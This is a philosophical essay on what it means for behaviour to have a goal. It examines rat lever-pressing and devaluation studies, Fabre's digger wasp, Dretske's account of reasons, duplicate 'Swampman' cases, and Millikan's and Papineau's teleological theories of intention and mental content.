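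One kind of link runs from the outcome to the action. Watson, Wiers and colleagues (2018), in *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming*, give the example of a person in whom the thought of a light coming on activates the movement of pushing the switch. Similarly, the box might bring pellets to a rat's mind, and the thought of pellets might bring pressing to mind, so the rat could press without any belief about what causes what.

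This link can't explain the devaluation result by itself, because the thought of a disgusting pellet is still a thought of a pellet and should bring pressing to mind just as well. The theory also has to account for the pellet's value. One way is to add a link in the other direction, so that starting to press brings the pellet to mind, and the pellet's current value then encourages or discourages the press. A rat that worked like this would pass the test. It would have a representation of the pellets and a state that depends on their value, but its link between pressing and pellets might be only an association.

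Experiments with free food show why it matters how food and action are linked in the rat. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that had learned two actions for two different foods, then stopped performing both when the food stopped coming. When the experimenters gave them one of the foods for free, the rats went back to the action that used to earn it. The food may have reminded them of something worth getting. It could also have become a signal for pressing, like a light or a tone, because a rat that presses repeatedly for pellets gets each pellet just before its next press. A representation of food could act as the same kind of signal without being a representation of a goal.

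Other evidence suggests that rats learn more than links between pairs of things. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which one response earned food during one signal, and a different response earned the same food during another. Both signals were paired with food equally often, and so were both responses, so the rats couldn't choose the right response using only signal-food or response-food links. They could choose it using a link from each signal to its own response, but such a link is a habit and shouldn't depend on what the food is worth. Yet the rats made the right response to each signal less often once the food had been devalued. The paper concludes that each signal probably calls up a whole relation, that *this* response brings food. This is closer to a belief about what an action does, though it still might not distinguish causing food from reliably coming before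 it.

An association that leads the rat to expect pellets after pressing is probably enough to satisfy an undemanding version of the representational view. Such an expectation would also count as belief-like in Yon and colleagues' sense. But the devaluation test doesn't establish the stronger claim that the rat acts on a belief about what its pressing causes.

Allen and Bekoff also doubted that beliefs and desires have to show themselves in behaviour of this rational kind. They suggested that a predator's "search image" or a bee's "cognitive map" might be about something even if the animal's response fails Heyes and Dickinson's tests. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that a mental state could cause a response that has no rational connection to what the state is about, but asked how anyone could then tell such a state from one that isn't about anything. That is a fair challenge to someone who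 claims to have found such a state, but it doesn't show that there are none. A rat pressing out of habit might well expect a pellet, even if the expectation makes no difference to the press. On the representational view, the press still wouldn't be for food, because the representation has to guide what the rat does.

The rats that pass the test are a problem for Skinner's argument that we can explain behaviour by going directly to the past. The illness is part of the rat's history too, as he could point out, but pressing the lever never made the rat ill. It learned about the lever on one occasion and about the illness on another, and something in the rat has to combine the two when it meets the lever again. This is compatible with the past-success view, which is that a history of success *can* be enough for a goal, not that animals have nothing else to guide them. But we can't always predict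 what a rat will do from what its earlier presses achieved, since two rats with the same successes at the lever can behave differently once one of them has developed an aversion to the food.

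## The wasp, the signal light and the duplicate: whose past success counts

A female digger wasp can stock its first nest correctly without practice or having watched another wasp do it, so no past success of its own explains why it drags its first paralysed cricket to its burrow. If it does this in order to feed its young, the relevant successes must be its ancestors'. But a rat in a Skinner box learned to press the lever from its own successes. An exact copy of that rat, created a moment ago, would have no past at all. Defenders of the past-success view disagree about whose successes count, and they also need to say whether an agent with no past successes can act for a goal.

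### The wasp that checks its burrow

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre studied wasps of the genus *Sphex*, which store crickets in burrows for their larvae to eat. The wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes down alone for a moment, then comes back up and pulls the cricket in. In an experiment he reported in 1879, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while the wasp was below. The wasp fetched it back to the entrance and again went down alone. Fabre repeated this forty times with one wasp, and it never pulled the cricket straight in.

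The visit, which had looked like a sensible check on the nest, now looked mindless. Keijzer (2013) traces the anecdote's later history in *The Sphex story*. H. G. Wells and two co-authors told it in a popular biology book in 1931, and the engineer Dean Wooldridge repeated it in 1963 without mentioning Fabre. The philosopher Daniel Dennett then used it for thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Other philosophers used the anecdote to draw conclusions about goals. For example, Peter Carruthers wrote that the wasp appears to have no conception of the overall goal of what it does.

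But Fabre's own results were mixed. In a different colony of the same species, the wasps stopped making the visit after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in. The next day, at another site, he found wasps that kept repeating the visit. He decided that the quick learners were a minority, without saying why. The 1931 book also mentioned that George and Elizabeth Peckham had tried the experiment on an American species and got a different result, but Wooldridge left this out. On two days, the Peckhams' wasp skipped the visit after they had moved its grasshopper four times, and on another day it did so after seven moves.

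The most thorough test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions, between two and eight centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten pulled the prey in before the end, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. So Keijzer is right that the endless loop is not standard, although twelve out of 31 is still a large share.

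The visit may also be more useful than it looks. Walter Teschner found that some digger wasps use it to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. They can skip the visit only if they learn another way to turn. Brockmann thought that repeating the visit was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

Keijzer suspects that the story appeals to people partly because the experimenter completely controls the wasp. In a study by Justin Barrett and Amanda Johnson, displays that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start them at will. If Keijzer is right, our feeling that the wasp isn't really pursuing a goal may be a reaction to the experimenter's control, which would make it poor evidence about the wasp.

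On the past-success view, the visit can have a purpose no matter how often the wasp repeats it. Wasps presumably make these visits because the visits helped their ancestors raise young. *The Origin of Species*, as quoted in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, describes an instinctive action as one that many individuals perform in the same way "without their knowing for what purpose it is performed". Darwin's wording implies that the action has a purpose the animal doesn't know.

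The cricket experiment is a poor test of the representational view. A wasp might still represent a full nest even if it repeats the visit forty times, and it might skip the visit after four just because it tends to drop any step it has performed several times in a row.

*Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, proposes a test that doesn't depend on finding a representation. An agent that fails to reach a goal should adjust what it is doing, try something else or give up. If it blindly repeats itself, like a washing machine stuck in one cycle, its behaviour is not directed at a goal. The wasp's visit looks like blind repetition, but its fetching was flexible. Brockmann put the prey somewhere new each time, and the wasps that completed her test found it and brought it back each time. It's also unclear that the visit had failed, since nothing was wrong with the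 nest. Someone who checks the stove whenever they leave the house, even after going back just for their keys, is overcautious, but the check still serves a purpose.

Another worry is whether the ancestors' survival counts as a success. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes William James's complaint that people treat survival as though the physical world contained a standard requiring it. Some wasps left descendants and others did not, and on James's view only an onlooker with interests can call the first result better. A defender of the past-success view can drop the word "success" and say only that the visits' past effects explain why wasps make them now. But then it is less obvious why the visits are *for* those effects. The problem seems smaller for the rat, because it wants the food.

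### How a light comes to control a press

On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, the past successes have to be the agent's own. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he asks how an animal's reasons can explain what it does if nerves and muscles already explain every movement. His main example is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on.

Dretske's answer depends on distinguishing two kinds of cause. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate them with a garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and a motor opens the door. The heat is the triggering cause, because it sets off the process. The structuring cause is the reason the thermostat was connected to the garage door and not to the furnace, so it explains why this trigger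 has this effect. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather.

In the rat, the light produces an inner state *C*, and *C* produces a movement *M*, the press. The light is the triggering cause of the press. To explain why *C* leads to pressing rather than scratching, we need a structuring cause. Dretske thinks we give this kind of explanation when we mention an agent's reasons.

He also needs a notion of information that doesn't presuppose a mind. An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. In a dry place, it may also indicate that the year was wet. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the strict definition, on which a sign indicates a fact only if, given certain fixed background conditions, the probability of the fact is one when the sign is present. So a sign can't *indicate* something false. For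 Dretske, a representation is a state that has the *function* of indicating something, and it can be false. An engineer gave the bending strip in a thermostat this function by connecting it to the switch because of what it indicates.

In the rat, reinforcement takes the place of the engineer. At first the light produces *C*, but *C* has no effect on the rat's paws. The rat sometimes hits the lever by accident, and food comes only when the light is on. Gradually *C* starts to cause pressing. A state that indicated the hum of a fan would also have been present during the presses that brought no food, so it wouldn't have gained the same control. *C* gained control because it indicates the light, and so it now has the function of indicating the light. If a reflection later produces *C* while the light is off, *C* misrepresents the light as being on. Dretske counts *C* as a simple belief that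 the light is on.

He explains desire by what reinforces behaviour. In Ludwig's summary, a basic desire for some result is the tendency for an inner indicator to become linked to a movement when the movement brings that result. Food strengthens pressing in a hungry rat but not in a full one, and the state that makes this difference is the desire for food. On this account, the rat can desire food without having a picture or description of it in its head.

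Dretske's account therefore combines the two main answers, since past success makes *C* a representation. But *C* represents the light, which is the circumstance in which pressing works, and not the food. The food is the goal because it is the result that reinforced the pressing. The account only partly satisfies someone who thinks that acting for a goal requires a state that stands for the goal, because it includes an inner representation but not one of the goal.

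The missing half matters in the devaluation test. Making the pellets unpleasant away from the lever leaves the link between *C* and pressing unchanged, so the link can't explain why a rat then presses less. Dretske can reply that pressing also requires a desire for those pellets, which the rat no longer has. But then something in the rat must connect pressing with those pellets in particular. His basic account better fits a rat that still presses out of habit.

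### Why the plant has no reasons

Dretske thought that plants do not act for purposes. Bauer quotes Dretske's claim, in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), that in purposeful action "the thinking must explain the doing". Dretske's example is a plant that changes colour. Botanists say that it does so "in order to" attract pollinators, but Dretske objects that it would change colour whether or not this attracted any.

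This is true, but a trained rat's next press will also happen whether or not it brings food. If the food stops for good, the rat will eventually stop pressing, whereas the plant would go on changing colour even if its pollinators disappeared. Only its descendants might change. So the objection to the plant depends on the idea that the results have to affect the individual whose behaviour we are explaining.

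Thermostats fail for a related reason, since their wiring serves the purposes of the people who installed them. Instinct is harder to exclude, because natural selection isn't an agent with reasons of its own. Dretske argues in *Explaining Behavior* that selection explains why the surviving animals are the ones with a useful connection, but not why any particular animal has that connection, which is explained by its genes. Similarly, auditions explain why everyone in an orchestra plays well, but not why the oboist does. This seems right about a single round of selection. Over many generations, though, selection affects which genes are common enough to come together in a new animal. It may therefore be part of the reason this wasp has its connections, whereas auditions are not part of the reason the oboist can play.

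The line between instinct and learning is also disputed. Dhein's *In Defense of Instinct Concepts* describes how arguments over it reshaped the study of animal behaviour in the twentieth century. Fabre's quicker wasps show why the line is hard to draw. They inherited the visit, but a few failures led them to drop it. If success then strengthened the new method of dragging the cricket straight in, Dretske might have to say that a wasp had a reason for skipping the visit but never had one for making it.

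Dretske's other requirements are modest. In *Minimal rationality* (2006), he requires an animal's thoughts to explain its behaviour, but not to be good reasons for it. A rat with a single learned link between a light and a lever would meet his requirements, but it would fail Bennett's unity condition because one mechanism covers everything it does. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, therefore treats Dretske's work as a theory of minimal agency, meant to separate the simplest agents from things that are not agents.

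Someone who accepts the broad past-success view can agree that the plant has no reasons. The botanists said only that the colour change happens in order to attract pollinators. Bauer points out that Dretske accepts natural functions when he explains representation. Dretske could therefore allow that the colour change has a function and still deny that the plant does anything for a purpose of its own.

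### Sea slugs and butterflies

Lockery and Stich asked whether nervous systems contain anything like Dretske's recruited indicators. In 1989 little was known about how reinforcement changes the brain, so they looked at Pavlovian conditioning in *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Several sensory neurons each respond to touch on one part of the siphon and connect to the neurons that move the gill. When experimenters repeatedly paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, the slug's gill response to that neuron grew stronger than its response to a sensory neuron they had not paired with shock. The change occurred at the connection between the sensory and motor neurons.

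This is close to what Dretske described. The neuron that gained influence was the one whose activity predicted the shock. Learning strengthened an existing connection rather than building a new one, but Lockery and Stich don't consider this a problem, because what the neuron indicated still explains why its connection was the one that changed.

The slug also shows that recruiting an indicator isn't enough for having a goal. The shock came whether or not the slug withdrew its gill, so nothing that withdrawing achieved can explain why the slug learned to do it. On Dretske's account, the rat has a goal only because the food depended on the press.

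Lockery and Stich then argue that Dretske's simple beliefs are poor models of human beliefs, which can be very specific. Oedipus believed it would be good to marry Jocasta, but not that it would be good to marry his mother. Someone can also believe a ring contains a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes.

They take an example from Dretske's book. Most monarch butterflies taste foul because they store a poison from the plants they feed on. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but taste fine. A bird that has eaten some foul monarchs avoids both kinds. Both produce a state *C* in the bird, which now makes it turn away. What does *C* represent?

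The bird learned from foul-tasting monarchs, so Lockery and Stich think Dretske has to say that its inner state *C* represents only those. But suppose a rat gets food for only some of its presses while the light is on. By the same reasoning, its inner state would represent only the flashes that went with food, although the rat has surely learned about the light. Dretske could instead say that *C* represents whatever produces it. Then *C* represents both monarchs and viceroys, and the bird that avoids a viceroy has made no mistake. But if *C* can never be wrong, it isn't much like a belief.

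Dretske has a reasonable answer about the light. Food was available only when it was on, even if not every press brought some, so the light explains better than any special set of flashes why the rat's inner state gained control. The butterfly case is harder. If viceroys were around while the bird was learning, *C* indicated butterflies with a certain look, which viceroys share. Strictly, it did not indicate monarchs, let alone foul-tasting ones.

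How much this matters depends on whose goals we want to explain. A thief who steals a ring for its diamond wants a diamond, not something that looks like one, and Dretske's account has trouble with that difference. We don't need such fine distinctions to explain why the rat presses for food when the light comes on. Lockery and Stich themselves conclude that his account is useful for animals. They say we need the rats' histories to explain why one presses when the light comes on and its identical twin does not, because a complete description of the nerves would not explain this.

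### Whether the belief explains the press

Ludwig objects that even in the rat, the belief can't explain the pressing in the way Dretske wants. On Dretske's account, *C* represents the light only once it has come to cause pressing because it indicated the light. The link between *C* and pressing therefore already exists by the time *C* represents anything. The link exists because *C* *indicated* the light during training, and the tree ring shows that something can indicate without being a belief. Similarly, a soldier's having a medal can't explain the bravery it was awarded for.

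Ludwig also puts this as a dilemma. If "*C* represents the light" means that *C* causes movement because it indicated the light, then the claim is that one thing explains another, which does not itself explain the movement. If it means only that *C* indicated the light, it can explain the movement, but then almost everything would have representations, because almost everything that has lasted for a while has indicated something.

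When Ludwig presented an earlier version of the paper, Dretske replied that mentioning what *C* represents points us to the explanatory fact. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then just mention that fact. One answer is that "the rat thinks the light is on" is shorter and we usually don't know the details of the training. That defends the way we talk, but it gives up the idea that the belief, as a belief, affects what the rat does.

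Ludwig also objects that a belief can lead to almost any behaviour. If I believe you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back or plan your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. If *C* gained its content by coming to cause one movement, that content can't explain why *C* later helps to cause a different one. Dretske could say that learning gives *C* a flexible role rather than a single effect, but then the example of a light and a lever no longer explains how that happens.

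These objections damage Dretske's attempt to show how reasons cause behaviour, but they do less damage to the claim that the rat presses in order to get food. Skinner's explanation, for instance, requires only that pressing in the light had brought food, not that the rat had a belief about the light.

### A rat with no past

Suppose that molecules come together by chance to form an exact copy of the trained rat. The light comes on, and the copy presses the lever, runs to the tray and eats the pellet. It seems obvious that it pressed the lever to get food. But it had never got food that way before, and it has no ancestors. The best-known version of this case is Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a copy of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp.

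Some theories that explain goals by representation face the same problem. Nanay (2014) points out in *Teleosemantics without Etiology* that if a mental state's evolutionary function explains what it is about, Swampman has no thoughts about anything, because nothing in him has a function. On Dretske's theory, the copied rat has no beliefs either, because reinforcement has not yet recruited any of its inner states. A representational view that doesn't tie representation to history can say that the copy represents food and presses to get it.

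Some philosophers accept that the duplicate has no purposes yet. According to Bauer, Ruth Millikan's general strategy is to offer a theoretical definition of function, not an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by the word. David Papineau compares such theories with the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine a clear liquid that tastes like water and isn't H₂O, but imagining it doesn't refute the discovery. Likewise, if functions in the actual world turn out to be products of selection, an imaginary creature formed by accident can't show otherwise.

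Many other facts about a thing depend on its past. A piece of paper formed by chance might be indistinguishable from a ten-pound note, and a shopkeeper would accept it, but it wouldn't be money. A newly formed duplicate of a person would seem to remember yesterday's breakfast, but it never ate one. If it can be mistaken about that, perhaps it can also be mistaken in thinking that it has long been trying to do things.

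Ludwig makes the duplicate harder to dismiss by asking us to imagine finding out that we are one ourselves. Suppose you became convinced that you had existed for only five minutes. You would stop trusting your memories of breakfast, but you would still say that you had just reached for the glass because you wanted a drink. Ludwig takes the fact that this example makes perfect sense to us as evidence against theories that require a history. Defenders of those theories can reply, as with water, that what makes sense to us is a poor guide to what a thing really is. But we only ever knew water from the outside, and it is harder to believe that we could be so wrong about what we are doing with a glass.

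The copied rat would soon have a past of its own. If its first press brings a pellet, and so do the next fifty, then by evening it is still pressing because pressing has brought food. The past-success view can now say that it presses in order to get food, which is strange, because nothing noticeable need have changed in the rat since the morning. By contrast, if a copied wasp's routine doesn't depend on its results, the routine would have no purpose on this view during the wasp's lifetime, and only its descendants' routines could have one.

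The duplicate again raises Ludwig's worry about whether content explains anything. If the copy behaves exactly like the original without any beliefs, the original's beliefs seem to make no difference. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, rejects the assumption behind this worry, that what a mental state can cause depends only on the microscopic structure inside the head.

### Replacing history

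Nanay prefers a notion of function that doesn't depend on the past, for a reason separate from Swampman. On the historical account, the function of my heart depends on what earlier hearts did. We then need to explain what makes those earlier things hearts, including the ones that never pumped properly. The usual answer is that they had the function of pumping blood, but function is what the account was supposed to explain.

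On his alternative, a trait's function is to do something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's survival and reproduction. He makes this precise by comparing the actual situation with other possible ones in which the trait does that thing. Doing it is the trait's function if it helps the organism in some situations that are fairly similar to the actual one, and more similar to it than any in which it doesn't help. A stopped heart is still for pumping, because pumping would help. Swampman's heart is for pumping too. Killing predators is not the function of wiggling one's ears, although it would be very useful, because no situation in which ear-wiggling kills predators is similar enough to ours.

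Nanay applies this only to simple representations that guide movement, not to beliefs and desires. To pick up a cup, a person has to represent where it is, how big it is and roughly how heavy it is. Representations of this kind could also help someone catch a live hand grenade, which is bad for survival. Nanay answers that the same information would have helped the person to duck. Such states, like Dretske's *C*, represent the circumstances of the action, not its goal.

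It's unclear whether the idea would work for goals. An untrained rat might bump the lever by accident. If such a bump brought food, that would help the rat, so by Nanay's test the bump seems to be for getting food. The past-success view excludes the bump because no earlier food led to it. Nanay says that how similar a situation has to be depends on what we are trying to explain, and this might exclude the bump too. But then whether the rat has a goal could depend on our interests.

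Barandiaran and Rama explain function by how an organism works now. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body needs blood to keep going, and the heart needs the rest of the body. They think behaviour is organised similarly. A habit maintains itself because each repetition makes the next one easier. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a web of habits that support and constrain one another can be an agent with something to lose.

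On this account, a goal is a state towards which the web of habits tends to steer behaviour, and nothing in the agent needs to encode it. Tending towards a state is not enough, since every animal tends towards death without having death as its goal. The goal has to shape the behaviour from the start, guide it round obstacles and affect what the agent does after it succeeds or fails. The first requirement excludes the rat's accidental bump. In their example, someone who comes across a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.

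A duplicate would have the same web of habits as the original, so it would have the same goals from its first moment. This fits what most people want to say about the copied rat. The account also implies that past success can't give a goal to behaviour that is no longer organised around one. Suppose both rats have come to dislike the pellets but keep pressing a lever that still delivers them, and leave them uneaten in the tray. The original has been rewarded for 500 presses and the copy for none, but on this account neither is pressing to get food.

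## Buying lilies to cheer up a friend: functional accounts of intention

Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. Unlike a rat at a lever, he can tell us what he is trying to do, so hardly anyone would deny that he has a goal and represents it. His reason for thinking lilies would cheer her up is less obvious. Sarah might love lilies, or dislike them but enjoy getting flowers of any kind, or lilies might have some special meaning for her. Butterfill uses this example to ask what makes one of these facts Ashwin's reason. Some philosophers look for the answer in Ashwin's mind, which fits the representational view. Others look at what makes such gifts succeed. If that means what made similar gifts succeed in the past, their answer extends the past-success view from lever presses to human intentions.

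### What makes a fact Ashwin's reason

Suppose Sarah loves lilies and they also have a special meaning for her, which Ashwin has never heard about. Both facts would justify buying her lilies, but the second can't explain why he went to the florist. Butterfill calls philosophers "mentalists" if they think that something in the agent's mind determines which fact is the reason, and he includes Donald Davidson and David Velleman. They would argue:

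1. Ashwin's intention is to cheer Sarah up.
2. He buys the lilies because he believes that she likes lilies.
3. Therefore, her liking lilies is one of his reasons for buying them.

Mentalists think that what Ashwin believes, rather than his believing it, justifies the purchase. If someone asked him why he chose lilies, he would say "She likes them", not "I believe that she likes them". What he believes also explains the purchase because he believes it. Davidson thought that explaining people differs in this way from explaining anything else. A meteorologist explaining a storm has to apply her own standards of good reasoning, and the storm has none, but when we explain what people do, the standards they apply to themselves matter too.

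Butterfill's "teleologists", who include Ruth Millikan and Rowland Stout, think that the reason depends on how the action works when it succeeds as it should:

1. Ashwin's intention is to cheer Sarah up.
2. A gift of lilies can cheer her up in the normal way only if she likes lilies.
3. Therefore, her liking lilies is one of his reasons for buying them.

Millikan understands "the normal way" historically. Earlier gifts of this kind cheered people up, which is part of why Ashwin now buys lilies, and they worked partly because the recipients liked lilies. Stout instead asks what the action is suited to achieve, whatever has happened before. We can describe the purchase as the first step in a process that ends with Sarah feeling better. If we have to assume that she likes lilies for that description to make sense, then her liking them is Ashwin's reason. An exact copy of Ashwin that formed by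 chance a minute ago could therefore have reasons on Stout's account but not on Millikan's. Only Millikan's account is a form of the past-success view.

Examples can't easily settle the dispute, because the mentalist and the teleologist can name the same reason every time. They disagree about whether the belief explains what the action needs in order to succeed, or the other way around. A teleologist can add a fourth step to the argument, that Ashwin must be acting on the belief that Sarah likes lilies, since that is what has to be true for his action to succeed normally. A mentalist can say instead that his action needs Sarah to like lilies because he is acting on that belief.

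In Butterfill's example, James also buys Sarah lilies, but he does so because she enjoys getting flowers. If Sarah turns out to dislike lilies but the flowers cheer her up anyway, James has succeeded in the normal way and Ashwin has been lucky. Since both men bought the same flowers for the same purpose, a teleologist needs to explain why their purchases have different normal conditions. Millikan answers that these conditions depend on the inner states behind the purchases, which can produce other actions too. The state behind Ashwin's purchase might also lead him to buy Sarah a scarf with lilies on it, while the state behind James's might lead him to buy tulips. This seems a good answer, but it means the teleologist needs inner states as much as the mentalist does.

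### Intentions as states with functions

Millikan's theory starts with behaviour that involves no intention. Suppose you smile whenever Millikan blinks, and your smiles make her blink more. In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, Millikan (2021) accepts that her blinking would then have the biological purpose of making you smile, even though no thought about smiles, conscious or unconscious, would be causing her to blink. A defender of the past-success view says the same about a rat that presses a lever out of habit.

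History also helps pick out what an animal is doing. A mouse running from a cat may also be running towards a broom and towards London. Millikan counts only running from the cat as the mouse's behaviour in the sense that interests biologists, because getting away from predators helped its ancestors survive, while getting closer to brooms and large cities did not. We could say what the running was for even if the mouse had no goal in mind.

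For Millikan, the *proper function* of a type of thing is the effect that explains why things of that type keep being reproduced. This is a general version of etiological function, which she applies to organs, instincts, learned behaviour, customs, words and conscious intentions. A *normal condition* is one we must mention to explain how earlier things of that type performed their function. It need not be common. As Artiga points out in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the presence of an egg is a normal condition for a sperm to perform its function, although very few sperm ever meet one.

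An intention differs from the conditioned blink because it represents its result. Millikan (1995) explains this kind of representation in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. Someone can use a list of groceries as a shopping list or as a record of what is already in the bag. If the list includes butter but the bag has none, the mistake is in the bag when the list is for shopping and in the list when it is a record. Millikan calls the shopping list *directive* and the record *descriptive*. An inner state is directive if its function is to guide the systems that use it so that they bring about what it represents.

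Ashwin's intention is therefore a state whose function is to guide him until Sarah is more cheerful, and it has that function even if she stays miserable. Millikan accepts that most desires may never be satisfied and that some can't be. She claims that the systems that form and use desires have survived because people sometimes got what they wanted and benefited from it.

Ashwin's ancestors don't need to have cheered up anyone called Sarah, either. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has had before, and the colour is still for hiding the animal, because the system that produced it has the function of matching the skin to its background. Millikan gives the same kind of explanation for desires that nobody has had before.

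### Representations that both describe and direct

Some representations both describe the world and direct action. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. Millikan thinks the call means both "there's food here" and "come here and eat". The chicks respond directly, without having to form a belief about the food, recall that they want to eat and work out what to do. Millikan names such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after an animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

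She suspects that human intentions are like this too. If Ashwin intends to visit Sarah at six, the intention will get him to her door, but he can also use it as information about his evening, for instance when someone asks him to work late. It would be wasteful for his brain to store the same plan again as a belief about the future. This would explain why people can't sincerely intend to do something without believing they will do it. Unlike the hen's call, which describes one thing and directs another, an intention describes the same future that it directs the person to bring about.

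Artiga objects that Millikan's theory makes *every* representation directive. On the usual version of the theory, a representation is directive if it is supposed to make the system that uses it produce some effect. But the theory also explains what any representation is about by the job of the system that uses it, and that job is always to produce some effect, so even a plain belief would count as directive.

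This would make the representational view too easy to satisfy. Suppose a light produces a state in a rat, and the state triggers a lever press purely out of habit. If that state counts as a representation, it would direct the rat to press, so it would represent a goal, though perhaps only the goal of pressing. Millikan avoids this result by denying that learning to respond to a stimulus is enough for representation. She requires a system that can produce different states for different circumstances, as a bee's dance changes with the direction of the nectar. But she thinks the cells in a frog's eye that respond to passing flies might produce very simple representations, since their firing varies with the time and place of the fly. It is therefore hard to distinguish simple representations from simple responses.

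### What a desire is selected to produce

David Papineau explains desires first, then beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes his view that what would satisfy a desire is the "effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". A desire is for food because selection favoured it, or the ability to form it, for getting people to obtain food. If someone with this desire goes to the fridge, the belief that sends them there is that it contains food, because that has to be true for going there to satisfy the desire.

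Eating also keeps people alive, so we might ask why the desire that leads them to eat isn't a desire for survival. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) answers by comparing desires with organs. The heart's pumping helps move oxygen round the body, but if there is no oxygen in the blood, the lungs may be at fault. The heart's specific function is pumping, its most immediate useful effect. Similarly, a desire for water has fulfilled its function once water is in the body, even if the stomach then fails to absorb it.

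His account also allows for success by luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, and finds a pool halfway there. It gets what it wanted, but its belief was false and didn't perform its own function, which was to guide the monkey to water in the stream.

Okasha thought that choosing one link in a chain of results as "the" goal was partly a matter of convention, and Papineau gives a reason for choosing an early link. Papineau's method works less well for a rat that presses a lever out of habit. If no desire controls the press, the component with a function is presumably the habit itself. The habit's most immediate useful effect is that the lever goes down, since whether food follows depends on the dispenser. The press would then be for moving the lever, which is not what defenders of the past-success view want to say.

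People also want things that are bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the desire to smoke, which often leads people to smoke although natural selection didn't favour it for doing so. Papineau thinks some functions come from selection through learning rather than the selection of genes, since no genes were selected for making him want a new iPhone. If a smoker wants a cigarette because earlier ones were rewarding, the desire may have acquired, through reinforcement, the function of getting the smoker to smoke, even though smoking does the smoker no good.

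On both theories, Ashwin has an inner state that represents the result he is after and guides what he does, as the representational view requires. Past success explains why the state represents that result. In Dretske's account of the trained rat, by contrast, the state recruited by learning represented the light but not the food. Someone who holds the representational view could accept everything Millikan says about Ashwin's intention and reject only her claim that behaviour such as the blink can have a purpose without any representation of it.

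### Whether history can supply the intention

The teleologist's first premise assumes that Ashwin intends to cheer Sarah up. The argument therefore shows at most how history could determine his *reason* for buying lilies. His goal still comes from his state of mind, as it does in the mentalist's argument. For past success to explain the goal too, it has to explain what makes his intention an intention to cheer Sarah up rather than to do something else.

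Millikan and Papineau answer that this intention has the function of making Sarah more cheerful. But Ashwin's earlier gifts may have cheered people up, made them smile, made them like him and given him a more pleasant evening. If all of these results encouraged him to give presents, his history doesn't obviously single out cheering people up as the function.

One reply is that the intention gets its content from the concepts it combines. Ashwin has used his concept of Sarah to keep track of her and his concept of being cheerful to tell how people feel, so each concept has its own history. This makes the problem smaller, because Ashwin has applied these concepts in many situations where people smiled without being cheerful or were cheerful without smiling. The teleologist still has to explain why Ashwin was tracking people's moods and not some outward sign of them.

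We could also find out what Ashwin would do if Sarah smiled only to be polite. If he noticed and tried something else, he probably wasn't just after a smile. But this evidence is about how his mind works now, and a critic might say that the present facts are enough without any history. Papineau compares such a critic to someone who insists that a watch needn't have had a designer, since all that matters is whether it shows the right time. He replies that every actual watch did have one, and that nobody can work out how a watch functions without thinking about what its parts were meant to do. That is a good reason to study the history of minds, but it doesn't show that Ashwin's intention is about cheering Sarah up *because of* that history.

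### The frog that snaps at pellets

The best-known objection to these theories is about frogs. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies but can also be passing pellets. Philosophers disagree about whether the brain state that makes it snap at a pellet represents a fly, food or just a small dark thing. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle which, because the same snaps that hit small dark things in the past also caught flies and got the frogs fed.

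The answer matters for goals because it determines whether the frog has made a mistake. Getting the pellet is a failure if the frog was after food, but a success if it was after a small dark thing. The homing torpedo raised the same difficulty, because its goal could be either the ship or the propeller noise. Defenders of a historical account hope to handle such cases better by asking which past results helped.

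Millikan argues that the frog's state represents frog food, because the system that uses the state is the one that catches prey. This system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore making a mistake, even though the pellet looks to it like a fly.

However, a frog also gains nothing from food that it can't digest, or from a fly that gives it a fatal infection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that, on Millikan's theory, the frog's state should represent something like uninfected food with no crow standing nearby. Papineau avoids adding these conditions by appealing to specific functions again. If the frog catches a fly and can't swallow it, the fault lies in the swallowing system. The prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught a flying insect, so the state represents a flying insect.

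Papineau once thought there was no fact about which system the frog's state belonged to, and so none about whether it represented an insect or something to fill the stomach. Karen Neander's work on specific functions changed his mind, but Neander herself concluded that the state represents a small dark thing. As Papineau understands her, she thought a healthy animal can't be malfunctioning just because its surroundings are unhelpful, so a healthy frog that snaps at a speck of mud hasn't misrepresented anything.

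Even if this principle holds for perception, it would be a poor guide to goals. An account of goals has to allow a healthy agent to fail through bad luck. If Sarah develops a temporary allergy to lilies on the day Ashwin brings them, his intention to cheer her up could fail even though nothing is wrong with him.

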